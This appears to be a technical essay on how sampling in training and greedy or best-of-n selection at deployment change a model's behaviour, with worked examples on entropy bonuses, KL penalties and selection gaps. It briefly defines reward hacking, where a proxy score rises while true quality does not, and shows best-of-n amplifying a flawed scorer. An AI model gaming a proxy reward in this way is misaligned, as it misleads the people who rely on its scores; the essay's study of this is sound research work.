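# Soft selection in training and hard selection at deployment: what changes when a model's randomness is removed

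## Soft and hard selection, and the gap between them

Soft selection spreads probability over several options, while hard selection takes the option with the highest score. Many AI systems learn under soft selection and then run under hard selection. For instance, a language model may draw each word at random during training, using probabilities that it computes, and then return the most likely word every time once it is in use. This switch changes the rule that turns scores into choices but leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, the same. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, describe this pairing as common in the later training of language models and in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and reward.

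The switch can raise performance or wreck it, and a model with only three possible answers is enough to show both.

### Softmax, temperature and greedy decoding

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

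Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. Dividing the scores by T is equivalent to raising the probabilities at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling them. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, so a token twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. High temperatures push all tokens towards equal probability. As T falls to zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one, and the softmax becomes the argmax, the function that returns the position of the largest score.

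Sampling draws the next token at random according to the softmax probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, which is the case T = 0. Several popular rules lie in between. Top-k and top-p sampling, for example, are soft rules that exclude the least likely tokens, rescale the remaining probabilities and draw from those. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

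Greedy decoding is still widely used. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point to Google's report on its Gemini models and to the standard programming interfaces through which developers call language models. But Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) observe in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that people who build on such interfaces increasingly sample instead. Knowing that a model is deployed is therefore not enough to tell which selection rule it uses.

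### Why training needs softness

Suppose a model gives three answers the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and only the last two are correct. Under hard selection it always returns the first answer, so it always fails. Raising the second answer's score slightly leaves the first answer's score highest, so the success rate stays at zero and its gradient gives training no direction for improvement. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) states the general result that the derivative of the argmax is zero except where the winner changes, where it is undefined. If the model instead samples from the softmax probabilities, adding 0.1 to the second score raises the success rate from 60% to about 61.2%, so training has a nonzero gradient to follow.

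Exploration is the other reason. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability, to increase the reward that the actions earn. Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, try out responses and raise the probability of the ones that earned more. In text generation, the action is a token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out that all the randomness in this process therefore comes from the policy. A deterministic policy would write the same response to a prompt every time, so training would provide no information about what another response might have earned. For example, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several responses to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's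 average. With a deterministic policy, the responses would be identical and a fixed scoring rule would give them the same reward. Every difference would then be zero, and the update would contain no information about reward.

Policies tend to lose their randomness as training goes on. An entropy bonus counteracts this by rewarding the policy for spreading probability across its options. The bonus is the policy's entropy, −Σ p(i) log p(i), multiplied by a weight τ and added to the reward. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. For a choice among a fixed list of options with reward r(i), the best policy under the combined objective gives option i a probability proportional to exp(r(i)/τ), which is a softmax over rewards with temperature τ. Yang and colleagues write that too small a weight fails to prevent the loss of randomness,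 while too large a weight makes the policy needlessly random. They add that researchers have obtained strong results both with and without the bonus.

### Human feedback and the tilted distribution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known application of these methods to language models. Developers first train a model to predict text and then to imitate good replies. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its sampled replies score well. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, which is the quality people care about. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stagnates or falls. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier,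 a program that checks the final answer or runs the code against tests.

A reward model is reliable only near the kind of text on which it learned. RLHF therefore usually includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Written KL(q‖π), it is the average of log(q(y)/π(y)) over responses y drawn from the policy q, where π is the reference model. It is zero when the two agree and grows as q favours responses that π makes rare. Training then looks for the policy q that maximizes

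E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(q‖π)

where E[r(y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from q. A larger β means a weaker penalty. The solution is the tilted distribution:

p(y) = π(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by the exponential of its reward, and Z rescales the total to one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the formula for p into KL(q‖p) yields log Z − β E[r(y)] + KL(q‖π), which is log Z minus β times the training objective. Since Z does not depend on q, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing KL(q‖p), which is zero only when q equals p. (Dymetman uses β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β here.) *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model in this formula as a prior belief, the exponential of the reward as evidence,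 and the tilted distribution as the updated belief.

The optimum of RLHF is thus a soft policy, and the objective averages over its random outputs without considering greedy decoding. In the three-answer example, let the two correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, with the starting probabilities as the reference. Sampling from the tilted distribution succeeds 60% of the time at β = 0, about 80% at β = 1 and about 92% at β = 2. Greedy choice succeeds 0% of the time until β passes 0.29, where each correct answer becomes more likely than the wrong one, and 100% of the time after that. At that crossing the sampled success rate has risen only from 60% to 67%, so someone watching sampled performance during training would see a modest improvement at the point where the greedy model switches from always failing to always succeeding.

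Without the penalty, rewards that only mark answers right or wrong don't determine how random the policy should be. Dymetman shows that a policy that always gives one correct answer scores the same as one that varies over all of them. As the penalty's weight approaches zero, however, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to correct responses. In the example, this gives probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so sampling and greedy choice both succeed every time. Dymetman argues that real models, which cannot represent this distribution exactly, tend instead to concentrate on a few correct outputs as the penalty weakens.

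### Selecting among whole responses

Selection can also happen after the model has finished writing. Best-of-n draws n responses independently from a model and returns the one that a reward model or verifier scores highest. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced soft best-of-n, which also draws n responses independently but then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β r(y)), where r(y) is the score of response y. The inverse temperature β plays the same role as 1/T in token sampling. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, so the procedure is equivalent to drawing a single response from the model. As β goes to infinity, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) likewise calls the argmax version hard selection.

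Best-of-n uses hard selection only in its final step. It still samples the candidates at random, then picks the one with the highest reward score, which may not be the most likely one. How well this works depends on the scorer. If three answers have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and only the last two are correct, a single draw succeeds 60% of the time. Best-of-four with a perfect verifier fails only if all four draws give the wrong answer, so it succeeds 97% of the time. With a scorer that ranks the wrong answer highest, it succeeds only if that answer is never drawn, so its success rate falls to 13%, well below that of a single draw.

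The Gumbel-max trick draws a sample from a softmax by dividing each score by T, adding independent random noise to each result, and taking the argmax. The noise must have a Gumbel distribution, which can be generated by computing −log(−log u) for a number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Soft selection is therefore equivalent to hard selection on noisy scores, and T sets the size of the noise. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) applies the trick to soft best-of-n by adding Gumbel noise divided by β to every reward score and returning the top candidate. As β grows, the noise shrinks and the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

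### The selection gap

The selection gap is a model's result under the selection rule used at deployment minus its result under the rule used in training, with the same weights. Comparing a model trained by sampling with another model trained for greedy use would mix the effect of the rule with the effect of different training. The result may be any measured quantity, such as accuracy, reward or the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. A positive gap means that switching rules helped if the quantity is accuracy, but that it hurt if the quantity is the rate of harmful replies.

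The gap can be positive or negative. The table reuses the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and shows the success rate under two assumptions about which answers are correct.

| Selection rule | Last two answers correct | Only the first answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 53% | 47% |
| Sampling, T = 0.2 | 32% | 68% |
| Sampling, T = 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| Greedy choice | 0% | 100% |

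For a model trained by sampling at T = 1 and deployed greedily, the gap is −60 percentage points in the middle column and +60 in the right-hand one. The model assigns the same probabilities in both columns, which differ only in whether the most likely answer is correct. In the middle column, the model puts most of its probability on correct answers but splits it between two of them, so each is less likely than a wrong answer, which greedy decoding then picks.

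When a model answers a question in one choice and sampling is correct with probability p, greedy choice raises the expected score by 1 − p if the most likely answer is correct and lowers it by p if that answer is wrong. Over a whole test, the gap equals the share of questions whose most likely answer is correct, minus the average probability of sampling a correct answer. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with three possible answers to which the model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If only the most likely answer is correct on 70 questions and the other two are both correct on the remaining 30, sampling scores 46% on average and greedy choice scores 70%. If 50 questions are of each kind, both methods score 50% on average.

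Although the average gap is zero, the switch to greedy choice changes the success rate on every one of those questions by 60 points, up or down. Greedy choice fails on half the questions however often a user asks again, whereas sampling would solve any of them within a few attempts. An average gap near zero is therefore no evidence that the two rules produce the same behaviour.

### The likeliest token and the likeliest response

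A language model generates a response one token at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable response.

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely response. Suppose the first token is a with probability 0.6 or b with probability 0.4. After a, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete response beginning with a has probability 0.3. After b, only one continuation is possible, so that response has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks a and returns a response with probability 0.3, even though the response beginning with b is more likely. The gap would be larger if a had sixty equally likely continuations, because greedy decoding would then return a response with probability 0.01. *Language Model Decoding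 as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (2022) states more generally that, for some models, greedy decoding can return a sequence arbitrarily less likely than the most likely one.

The three responses in this example have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the same as the three answers in the table. Suppose only the response beginning with b is correct. Sampling succeeds 40% of the time. Choosing the most likely whole response always succeeds, while choosing the most likely token at each step always fails. Both rules are hard selection, but their selection gaps have opposite signs on the same model and question, so a claim about hard selection must include what the argmax is taken over.

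The same gap appears at low temperatures above zero. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sampling token by token at a low temperature differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole responses, and they call the belief that the two are the same a common misconception. The token-level rule adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a token, then raises the sum to a power. Sharpening whole responses raises each response's probability to the power before adding, which favours a token with one very likely continuation over a token with many middling ones. At T = 0.25, which corresponds to the fourth power, the token-level rule in the example picks b 16% of the time, while whole-response sharpening picks it 61% of the time. A later paper, *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), proves that the two distributions can be almost disjoint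 even for strings of two tokens.

The most likely response is also not always desirable. Welleck and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but nobody would expect to see it. They also report that exhaustive searches for translation models' most likely output often returned an empty sequence. Greedy decoding's failure to find the most likely response may therefore sometimes be an advantage.

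### Where selection happens, and what evidence can show

Language models most commonly select among tokens, sampling them during training and switching to greedy decoding or a lower temperature at deployment. Similarly, in simulated robots and other control systems, a policy adds random noise to a continuous action, such as a force on a joint, during training and applies the action without the noise at deployment. Selection among whole responses uses reward scores instead of the policy's own probabilities, and often involves no further training of the model that generates the candidates.

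Selection inside a neural network can decide which component to use, and soft selection may then mean blending the options. The Gumbel-softmax, which Maddison and colleagues call the Concrete distribution, adds Gumbel noise to the options' scores and replaces the argmax with a softmax, so the network computes with a weighted mixture. Maddison and colleagues train on the mixture and test with discrete choices. A relaxed network may therefore not use a single, unmixed option until the test, whereas a language model that samples has produced single tokens throughout its training. When a network trains with a weighted mixture of components and runs with one component in each place, its selection gap is called the discretization gap. Some methods narrow this gap by making the choice hard during training too and using the soft choice's gradient, a technique called the straight-through estimator.

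Several kinds of evidence bear on the selection gap, and they support different conclusions. A proof can cover every system that meets its assumptions, or establish that a bad case exists, but it doesn't show how often real systems resemble that case. For example, *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) constructs a task in which a policy trained with noise and deployed without it falls short of the best deterministic policy by an amount that grows with the noise. Simulated control tasks let researchers vary the training noise and measure the gap directly, as *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does with a simulated swimmer, but the policies are far simpler than a language model. Experiments on relaxed networks measure how much performance drops when a single component replaces a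 mixture, but that result may not carry over to sampled tokens.

Best-of-n experiments are well suited to studying reward hacking because researchers can compare the selected candidate's proxy score with an independent measure of quality. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (2026) studies models that control robots from images and instructions. In its experiments, moderately soft selection did better than the hard maximum, but very soft selection lost most of the benefit. Comparing two deployment rules in this way does not by itself measure a selection gap, because neither rule is necessarily the one used in training.

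Studies of trained language models measure the systems people use, but they often vary only the test temperature. If the training temperature is unknown, a drop in accuracy at T = 0 could come from a mismatch with training or from a model whose most likely answers are poor. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the training rule and hold the deployment rule fixed. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) does this for best-of-n and other strategies. For best-of-n, it works out the probability that a response would be selected and trains the model on that probability instead of the probability of writing the response once.

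## Proofs about removing randomness from a trained policy

Switching from soft to hard selection never lowers the expected score of a single choice among fixed scores. When a policy makes many choices in a row, the switch may lower the expected score, because an entropy bonus or a KL penalty changes the values that the early choices depend on.

### One decision

Suppose K options have fixed scores and the best score exceeds the second best by a margin Δ. Under a softmax at temperature T, every other option has at most exp(−Δ/T) times the probability of the best one, so the chance of missing the best option is at most (K − 1)·exp(−Δ/T). No faster rate is possible, since the runner-up alone has a probability of at least exp(−Δ/T)/K. At T = 0.1, the softmax misses the best option at most 0.04% of the time with ten options and a margin of 1, but 47.5% of the time with two options and a margin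 of 0.01.

A second bound limits the expected score lost by sampling from the softmax instead of always taking the best option, and it holds without a margin. The softmax at temperature T maximizes the expected score plus T times the entropy. Always taking the best option gives the top score with zero entropy, so the softmax's total must be at least the top score. Its expected score is therefore below the top score by at most T times its entropy. Entropy over K options is at most log K, so the loss is at most T log K, or 0.23 for ten options at T = 0.1.

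Near ties make the first bound shrink more slowly but hardly affect the second. With two options, the loss peaks at about 0.28T, when the margin is about 1.3T. A smaller margin makes wrong choices more common but reduces the loss from each one.

That reassurance no longer holds when the scores are only estimates, because two options with nearly equal estimates may have very different true values. Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, study a model that predicts the value of each option and a program that picks one option from each of several groups. They train the model with softmax choices and deploy it with argmax. Their theorem limits the value lost at deployment to the number of groups times the excess training loss, plus a term that shrinks like exp(−margin/T). The proof assumes that the best option in every group leads by a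 fixed margin, both under the true values and under the model's predictions throughout training. They expect this to hold in most contexts of interest, but if a model begins with nearly equal predictions, the margin would have to be tiny, and so would the temperature. The bound also assumes that the model can choose as well as someone who knows the true values. If those values depend on a coin flip that the inputs don't reveal, training can reach its lowest loss while the choices still lose value.

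The bound T log K grows slowly with the number of options K, but K can be enormous. *DIRECTOR* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender system that learns with a soft matching of items to list positions and serves users with a hard matching. There are about 3.7 × 10^16 ways to choose and order 10 items out of 50, so the bound for a softmax over whole lists would be about 38T.

### Early choices that depend on later randomness

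Now suppose a policy first enters branch A or branch B, then takes an action there. Branch A has one action, with a reward of 1. Branch B has ten actions, each with a reward of 0.8, so the best plan is to enter A.

Suppose training uses an entropy bonus with weight τ = 0.1. The policy's first choice then depends on each branch's soft value, which includes the bonus it can earn inside:

V = τ log Σ exp(r/τ)

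Here r is the reward of an action, and the sum runs over the K actions in the branch. *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (Smirnova and Dohmatob, 2019) calls this quantity a smoothed maximum. It lies between the largest reward and the largest reward plus τ ln K. Branch A has a soft value of 1. Branch B has a soft value of 0.8 + 0.1 ln 10 = 1.03, because its ten actions are equally good and so it gets the full bonus of τ ln K.

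The optimal soft policy enters each branch with probability proportional to exp(V/τ), so it enters B 57.5% of the time and earns 0.885 on average. Its greedy version always enters B and earns 0.8. The more likely branch changes at τ ≈ 0.087, where τ ln 10 equals the reward difference of 0.2.

| Entropy weight τ | Probability of entering B | Reward when sampling | Reward when greedy | Selection gap |
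|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15% | 0.969 | 1 | +0.031 |
| 0.08 | 45% | 0.910 | 1 | +0.090 |
| 0.09 | 52% | 0.896 | 0.8 | −0.096 |
| 0.10 | 57.5% | 0.885 | 0.8 | −0.085 |
| 0.20 | 79% | 0.843 | 0.8 | −0.043 |

As in the earlier three-answer example, sampled performance gives little sign of the greedy policy's sudden change. Lowering the sampling temperature after training doesn't help, because it strengthens the policy's existing preference, which is for B when τ is above 0.087. Only a smaller entropy weight during training changes which branch the policy prefers.

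Selecting the most likely whole path, instead of the most likely action at each step, would also fix the problem. At τ = 0.1, the single path through A has a probability of 42.5%, while each of the ten paths through B has 5.8%. This follows from a general result in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026). When each action has a deterministic outcome, the optimal soft policy generates each path with probability proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of its total reward divided by τ. The most likely path therefore has the best combination of reward and reference probability.

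The same paper proves that a policy's shortfall on the regularized objective equals τ times the KL divergence from its distribution over paths to the optimal one. A greedy policy follows a single path here, so its divergence is minus the log of that path's probability under the optimal policy. In the two-branch example, the shortfall is 0.086 for always entering A and 0.286 for a fixed path through B. Any greedy policy is therefore worse than the soft optimum on the training objective, though it can earn more reward, as always entering A does.

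### Greedy choice under a KL penalty

A KL penalty leaves a similar mark. Write τ for the penalty's weight, which appeared earlier as 1/β. In logarithms, the form that appears in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), the tilted distribution is

log p(y) = log π(y) + r(y)/τ + constant

where π is the reference model. Multiplying by τ shows that the most likely response under p is the one that maximizes r(y) + τ log π(y). Removing the randomness therefore doesn't remove the penalty's influence, and the greedy policy still favours responses that the reference model found likely.

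If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and τ = 0.1, greedy choice returns the rarer answer only if its reward is higher by more than 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 0.22. If its reward is higher by 0.2, sampling returns it 45% of the time, while greedy choice never does. When a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the largest possible difference is 1, which at τ = 0.1 can overcome a reference ratio of about 22,000 to 1. Greedy choice would still not return a correct response that was a million times less likely under the reference model than some wrong response.

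For a policy that acts step by step, *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives the corresponding soft value of a state s:

V(s) = τ log Σ π(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

Q(s,a) is the soft value of taking action a and continuing optimally. The paper treats the entropy bonus as the special case of a uniform reference policy. This holds when every state offers the same number of actions, because the KL divergence from a uniform reference is then a constant minus the entropy. The two-branch example does not meet that condition. A uniform reference gives each action in B probability 0.1, so B's soft value is 0.8 and the greedy policy correctly enters A.

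The failure returns if both branches have ten actions but nine of the actions in A are worth nothing. A's soft value is then 1 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.77, below B's 0.8. Under a KL penalty, the soft value therefore depends on how much reference probability falls on good continuations, rather than on how many actions exist. A language model has the same vocabulary at every step, so this second version resembles it more closely. An opening that leads to the best answer through one unlikely continuation can have a lower soft value than an opening with many acceptable ones.

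### How fast the error shrinks

With an entropy bonus or KL penalty, the regularized optimum scores at least as well on the training objective as the policy that maximizes reward alone. Its reward is therefore lower by at most τ times that policy's divergence from the reference. This bound is linear in τ and holds for other regularizers too.

Müller and Cayci (2024) prove a much faster rate in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. Their setting has finitely many states and actions, and rewards are discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step. They assume that the reference policy gives every action positive probability and that every state is visited. The reward lost by the optimal soft policy then falls like exp(−Δ/τ), up to powers of τ, where Δ is the smallest loss from taking a suboptimal action in any state and acting optimally afterward.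 They also prove a matching lower bound, so the exponent is exact.

In the two-branch example, Δ is 0.2. At τ = 0.02, sampling lowers the reward by only 0.00009, whereas the linear bound over the eleven paths allows a loss of up to 0.048.

Müller and Cayci measure the loss of the sampled policy, but their result also implies that the greedy policy has no loss once τ is low enough. As τ falls, the probability of every suboptimal action tends to zero, while at least one optimal action in each state keeps a substantial probability. Below some threshold, the most likely action in every state is therefore optimal, although the sampled policy still has a small loss at any τ above zero.

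The threshold can be very low when there are many decisions. With an entropy bonus, each later decision adds at most τ log K to a soft value. Over an endless sequence of decisions, the total is at most γτ log K/(1 − γ), and greedy choice is guaranteed to be optimal if Δ exceeds this total. For K = 10, Δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, τ must be below 0.0009 to meet this condition. In the two-branch example, which has only one later decision, τ below 0.087 was enough. The condition is for the worst case, so greedy choice may still be optimal at larger values of τ.

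The natural remedy is to lower τ gradually during training. Smirnova and Dohmatob analyse this for dynamic programming, which computes values from a known model of the task. If each iteration multiplies τ by a number smaller than the discount factor, the values converge to the true optimum as fast as they would without the bonus. If τ shrinks more slowly, for instance as one over the number of iterations, the error falls at the same rate as τ. They add that lowering τ too quickly can make the policy explore too little, and their theorem does not give a schedule for a particular task.

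Müller and Cayci also work out the best fixed weight τ for the entropy bonus, given the amount of training. Natural policy gradient, a method that adjusts its steps to how much they change the policy's probabilities, approaches the regularized optimum at a rate of exp(−τηk) after k updates of size η. Balancing this against exp(−Δ/τ) gives τ = √(Δ/(ηk)) and an overall error of roughly exp(−√(Δηk)). Without the bonus, the same method reaches exp(−Δηk), which is faster. With exact gradients, then, the entropy bonus does not improve the final rate. The argument for using it is that it helps exploration when the policy learns from samples, which these calculations leave out.

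### Which optimal policy remains

When a task has several optimal policies, the fading bonus determines which one the soft policy approaches. In the finite setting, Müller and Cayci prove that the soft policy tends to the optimal policy with the smallest divergence from the reference, summed over the states that optimal policy visits.

In this limit, the policy can still choose one action more often than another that is equally good. If every action in the two-branch example is worth 1, both branches are optimal, but B's soft value exceeds A's by τ ln 10. The policy divides soft values by τ, which cancels the factor of τ in this gap, so it enters B with probability 10/11 however small τ becomes. Greedy deployment always enters B, although B's reward is no higher than A's.

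Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use separate parameters for the two roles of τ. Their "temperature decoupling gambit" computes the soft values with a weight σ, then applies a softmax to them at temperature τ, with σ falling faster than τ. They prove that the policy converges to the reference policy restricted to optimal actions. If the reference is uniform, the limiting policy chooses among the optimal actions in each state with equal probability. In their three-state test, ordinary soft training settled on one of two equally good actions in the starting state, while the decoupled version kept both.

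With σ = τ², the policy in the modified two-branch example enters B with odds of 10^τ to 1, which become even as τ approaches 0. The method also fixes the original example: at τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, B's soft value is 0.823, so the sampled policy enters B only 15% of the time and the greedy policy enters A. The final softmax never changes the order of the options, so the greedy choice depends on σ alone, and lowering the sampling temperature at deployment can't substitute for lowering the entropy weight in training.

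The choice among optimal policies can matter even though they all have the same average reward. In another example by Jhaveri and colleagues, one action leads to a total reward of 2 and another leads to 0 or 4 with equal chance. If a policy keeps both actions equally likely, they tie exactly under hard selection, and a tie-breaking rule or a small numerical error determines which one is chosen. The deployed system would then always take the safe option or always take the gamble, for reasons unrelated to average reward.

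The convergence proof requires the reference policy to give the best actions at least some fixed positive probability. Jhaveri and colleagues give an example where this condition fails: the policy chooses a number between 0 and 1, and only 1/2 earns a reward. A uniform reference policy has zero probability of choosing exactly 1/2, so the soft values converge to zero instead of one.

### Training with noise in the actions

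*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* covers controllers that train with noise in their continuous actions and run without it. It assumes that changing an action by some distance changes the total reward by at most L times that distance. The noise has mean zero and a standard deviation of at most σ in each of d dimensions (this σ is unrelated to the entropy weight above).

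Under these assumptions, switching off the noise changes a given controller's reward by at most L√d·σ in either direction, which directly bounds the selection gap. If training finds the optimum for noisy actions, the deployed controller earns at most 2L√d·σ less reward than the best possible noiseless controller. The proof of this second result applies the first bound twice, once to each controller.

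In the paper's constructed task, the shortfall is at least 0.28L√d·σ, so linear growth with noise is unavoidable in general. The reward rises to a peak with slope L and falls on the other side with slope L/2. If the controller aims at the peak, noise often moves its action onto the steep side, so the best noisy controller aims slightly towards the gentle side. With L = 1, a peak reward of 1 and uniform noise with σ = 0.3, training settles 0.17 away from the peak and gives an average reward of 0.83. Without the noise, the same controller gets 0.91, while aiming at the peak would give 1. The selection gap is therefore positive, but training under noise still leaves the controller 0.09 below the peak reward.

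Using less noise reduces this loss but slows learning. If the noise level doesn't depend on the target error ε, the number of samples the theory requires grows as 1/ε³, and the noise adds its own error. Shrinking the noise in proportion to ε removes that extra error but raises the requirement to 1/ε⁵ or 1/ε⁷, depending on how smooth the task is. Halving the error then takes 32 or 128 times as many samples, instead of 8. The paper presents these rates as evidence that convergence is possible, not as practical guidance. The rates also assume that the noise level stays constant during training, whereas practitioners commonly let training adjust it.

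### Softmax training with greedy deployment

Ayoub and colleagues give the closest formal description of the switch from soft to hard selection in language models. They define a greedification map, which takes a policy and a state and returns the policy's most likely action there, with a fixed rule for ties. Applying the map to every softmax policy that training could produce gives the set of deployable policies. This set is finite, even though there are infinitely many softmax policies, because a deterministic policy only assigns one of finitely many tokens to each text it could reach within the length limit.

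Ayoub and colleagues use this finiteness to study discounting, which multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor γ slightly below one for each reasoning token. They prove that for every γ close enough to one, the best deployable policies have the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful responses. They also bound how close γ must be to one, but the required distance shrinks faster than exponentially as the number of states grows, and a language model has a state for every possible partial response. The bound therefore gives no usable value of γ, and they suggest instead searching for the smallest γ that preserves training accuracy.

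Their theorem compares deployable policies with one another. It doesn't prove that training a softmax policy and then applying the map yields the best of them, and the two-branch example shows that with an entropy bonus it may not. Their experiments test the discount under greedy decoding. For example, a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 solved 91.1% of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test with or without discounting, but discounting shortened its average response from 218 tokens to 170. Since decoding was greedy in both cases, this comparison measures the effect of discounting, not the selection gap.

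They periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, which would weaken the original reference's influence. If each round reached its optimum, k rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(kr/τ), as if the penalty's weight were τ/k. The rarer answer in the earlier example would then need a lead of 0.22 after one round and 0.022 after ten.

### Assumptions that fail for language models

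Some of this mathematics applies directly to language models. Adding a token to a text is deterministic, so the optimal token-by-token policy generates the tilted distribution over whole responses. The softmax bounds also apply, since they hold for any logits. But guarantees about deployed performance require conditions that language models rarely meet.

The margin Δ is the smallest amount by which a suboptimal action falls short of the best one in any state. For a language model, the states include a vast number of texts in which two next tokens are almost equally good. A single near tie makes the guaranteed rate slow, even if it would hardly affect average performance. The bounds without a margin are no more useful for long responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 1,000 tokens, the entropy can reach about 11,500, so for rewards between 0 and 1 the linear bound doesn't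 rule out any possible loss unless τ is below about 0.00009.

The result on action noise does not apply to tokens, for a different reason. It assumes that small changes in an action have small effects, but tokens have no natural distance for which this is true. For example, replacing a plus sign with a minus sign can turn a correct solution into a wrong one.

Most of the theorems also describe the exact optimum of the training objective, as if training could set the probabilities in each state independently. A language model uses the same weights for every text and may miss that optimum. Dymetman's prediction of collapse under a weak KL penalty assumes that the model does miss it. Suppose the model can represent only two policies. One gives varied answers, is correct 99% of the time and has a divergence of 2 from the reference. The other always gives the same correct answer and has a divergence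 of 20. The repetitive policy scores higher when τ is below 0.01/18, or about 0.0006, because the one-point gain in accuracy then outweighs the penalty for the extra divergence.

The repetitive policy has a selection gap of zero because sampling and greedy decoding return the same answer. A small gap after training with a weak penalty may therefore come from lost variety, even when the policy is far from the optimum the theorems describe.

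## Proofs about soft and hard best-of-n

A larger pool gives best-of-n more chances to find a good response, but also more chances to find one whose reward score is too high. The theory addresses when the harm outweighs the benefit and whether softer selection helps.

### The procedure and its limits

Soft best-of-n draws n responses from the reference model, gives each a proxy score r(i), and returns response i with probability exp(β r(i)) / Σ exp(β r(j)), where the sum runs over the n candidates. As β rises from zero to infinity, the rule goes from a single random draw to ordinary best-of-n. With n = 1, the scores have no effect, and as n grows at a fixed β, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution, which is the optimum of training with a KL penalty.

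If the model learned by sampling single responses, n = 1 reproduces the training rule. The selection gap is then the result at the chosen n and β minus the result at n = 1.

### A pool of three candidates

Suppose three candidates have proxy scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and true values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Hard selection returns the first, which has a true value of 0.2. Soft selection at β = 5 returns them with probabilities of 59%, 36% and 5%, for an average true value of 0.43. If the first candidate's true value were 0.9, hard selection would give 0.9 and soft selection would average about 0.84.

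| β | Top candidate worth 0.2 | Top candidate worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Infinite (hard) | 0.20 | 0.90 |

At β = 5, soft selection's expected true value is 0.23 higher than hard selection's when the top candidate is a dud and about 0.06 lower when it isn't. Soft selection is therefore better on average if the top candidate is a dud more than about 19% of the time. When soft selection picks one of the other two candidates, the true value averages 0.76, so soft selection beats hard selection whenever the top candidate's expected true value is below 0.76.

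Hard best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?*, while soft best-of-n depends on the distances between them. In soft best-of-n, doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β that works with one reward model may make selection far too sharp or too weak with another.

### Distance from the reference model

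One way to measure the strength of selection is the KL divergence between the returned responses and the reference model. For hard best-of-n it obeys

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Aminian and colleagues credit this bound to Beirami and colleagues. If all possible responses are ranked by proxy score and x is a response's percentile, from 0 to 1, then the percentile of a single draw is uniformly distributed. The percentile of the best of n draws has density n·x^(n−1), so best-of-n is n·x^(n−1) times as likely as a single draw to produce a response at percentile x. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the responses that best-of-n selects, is log n − (n − 1)/n.

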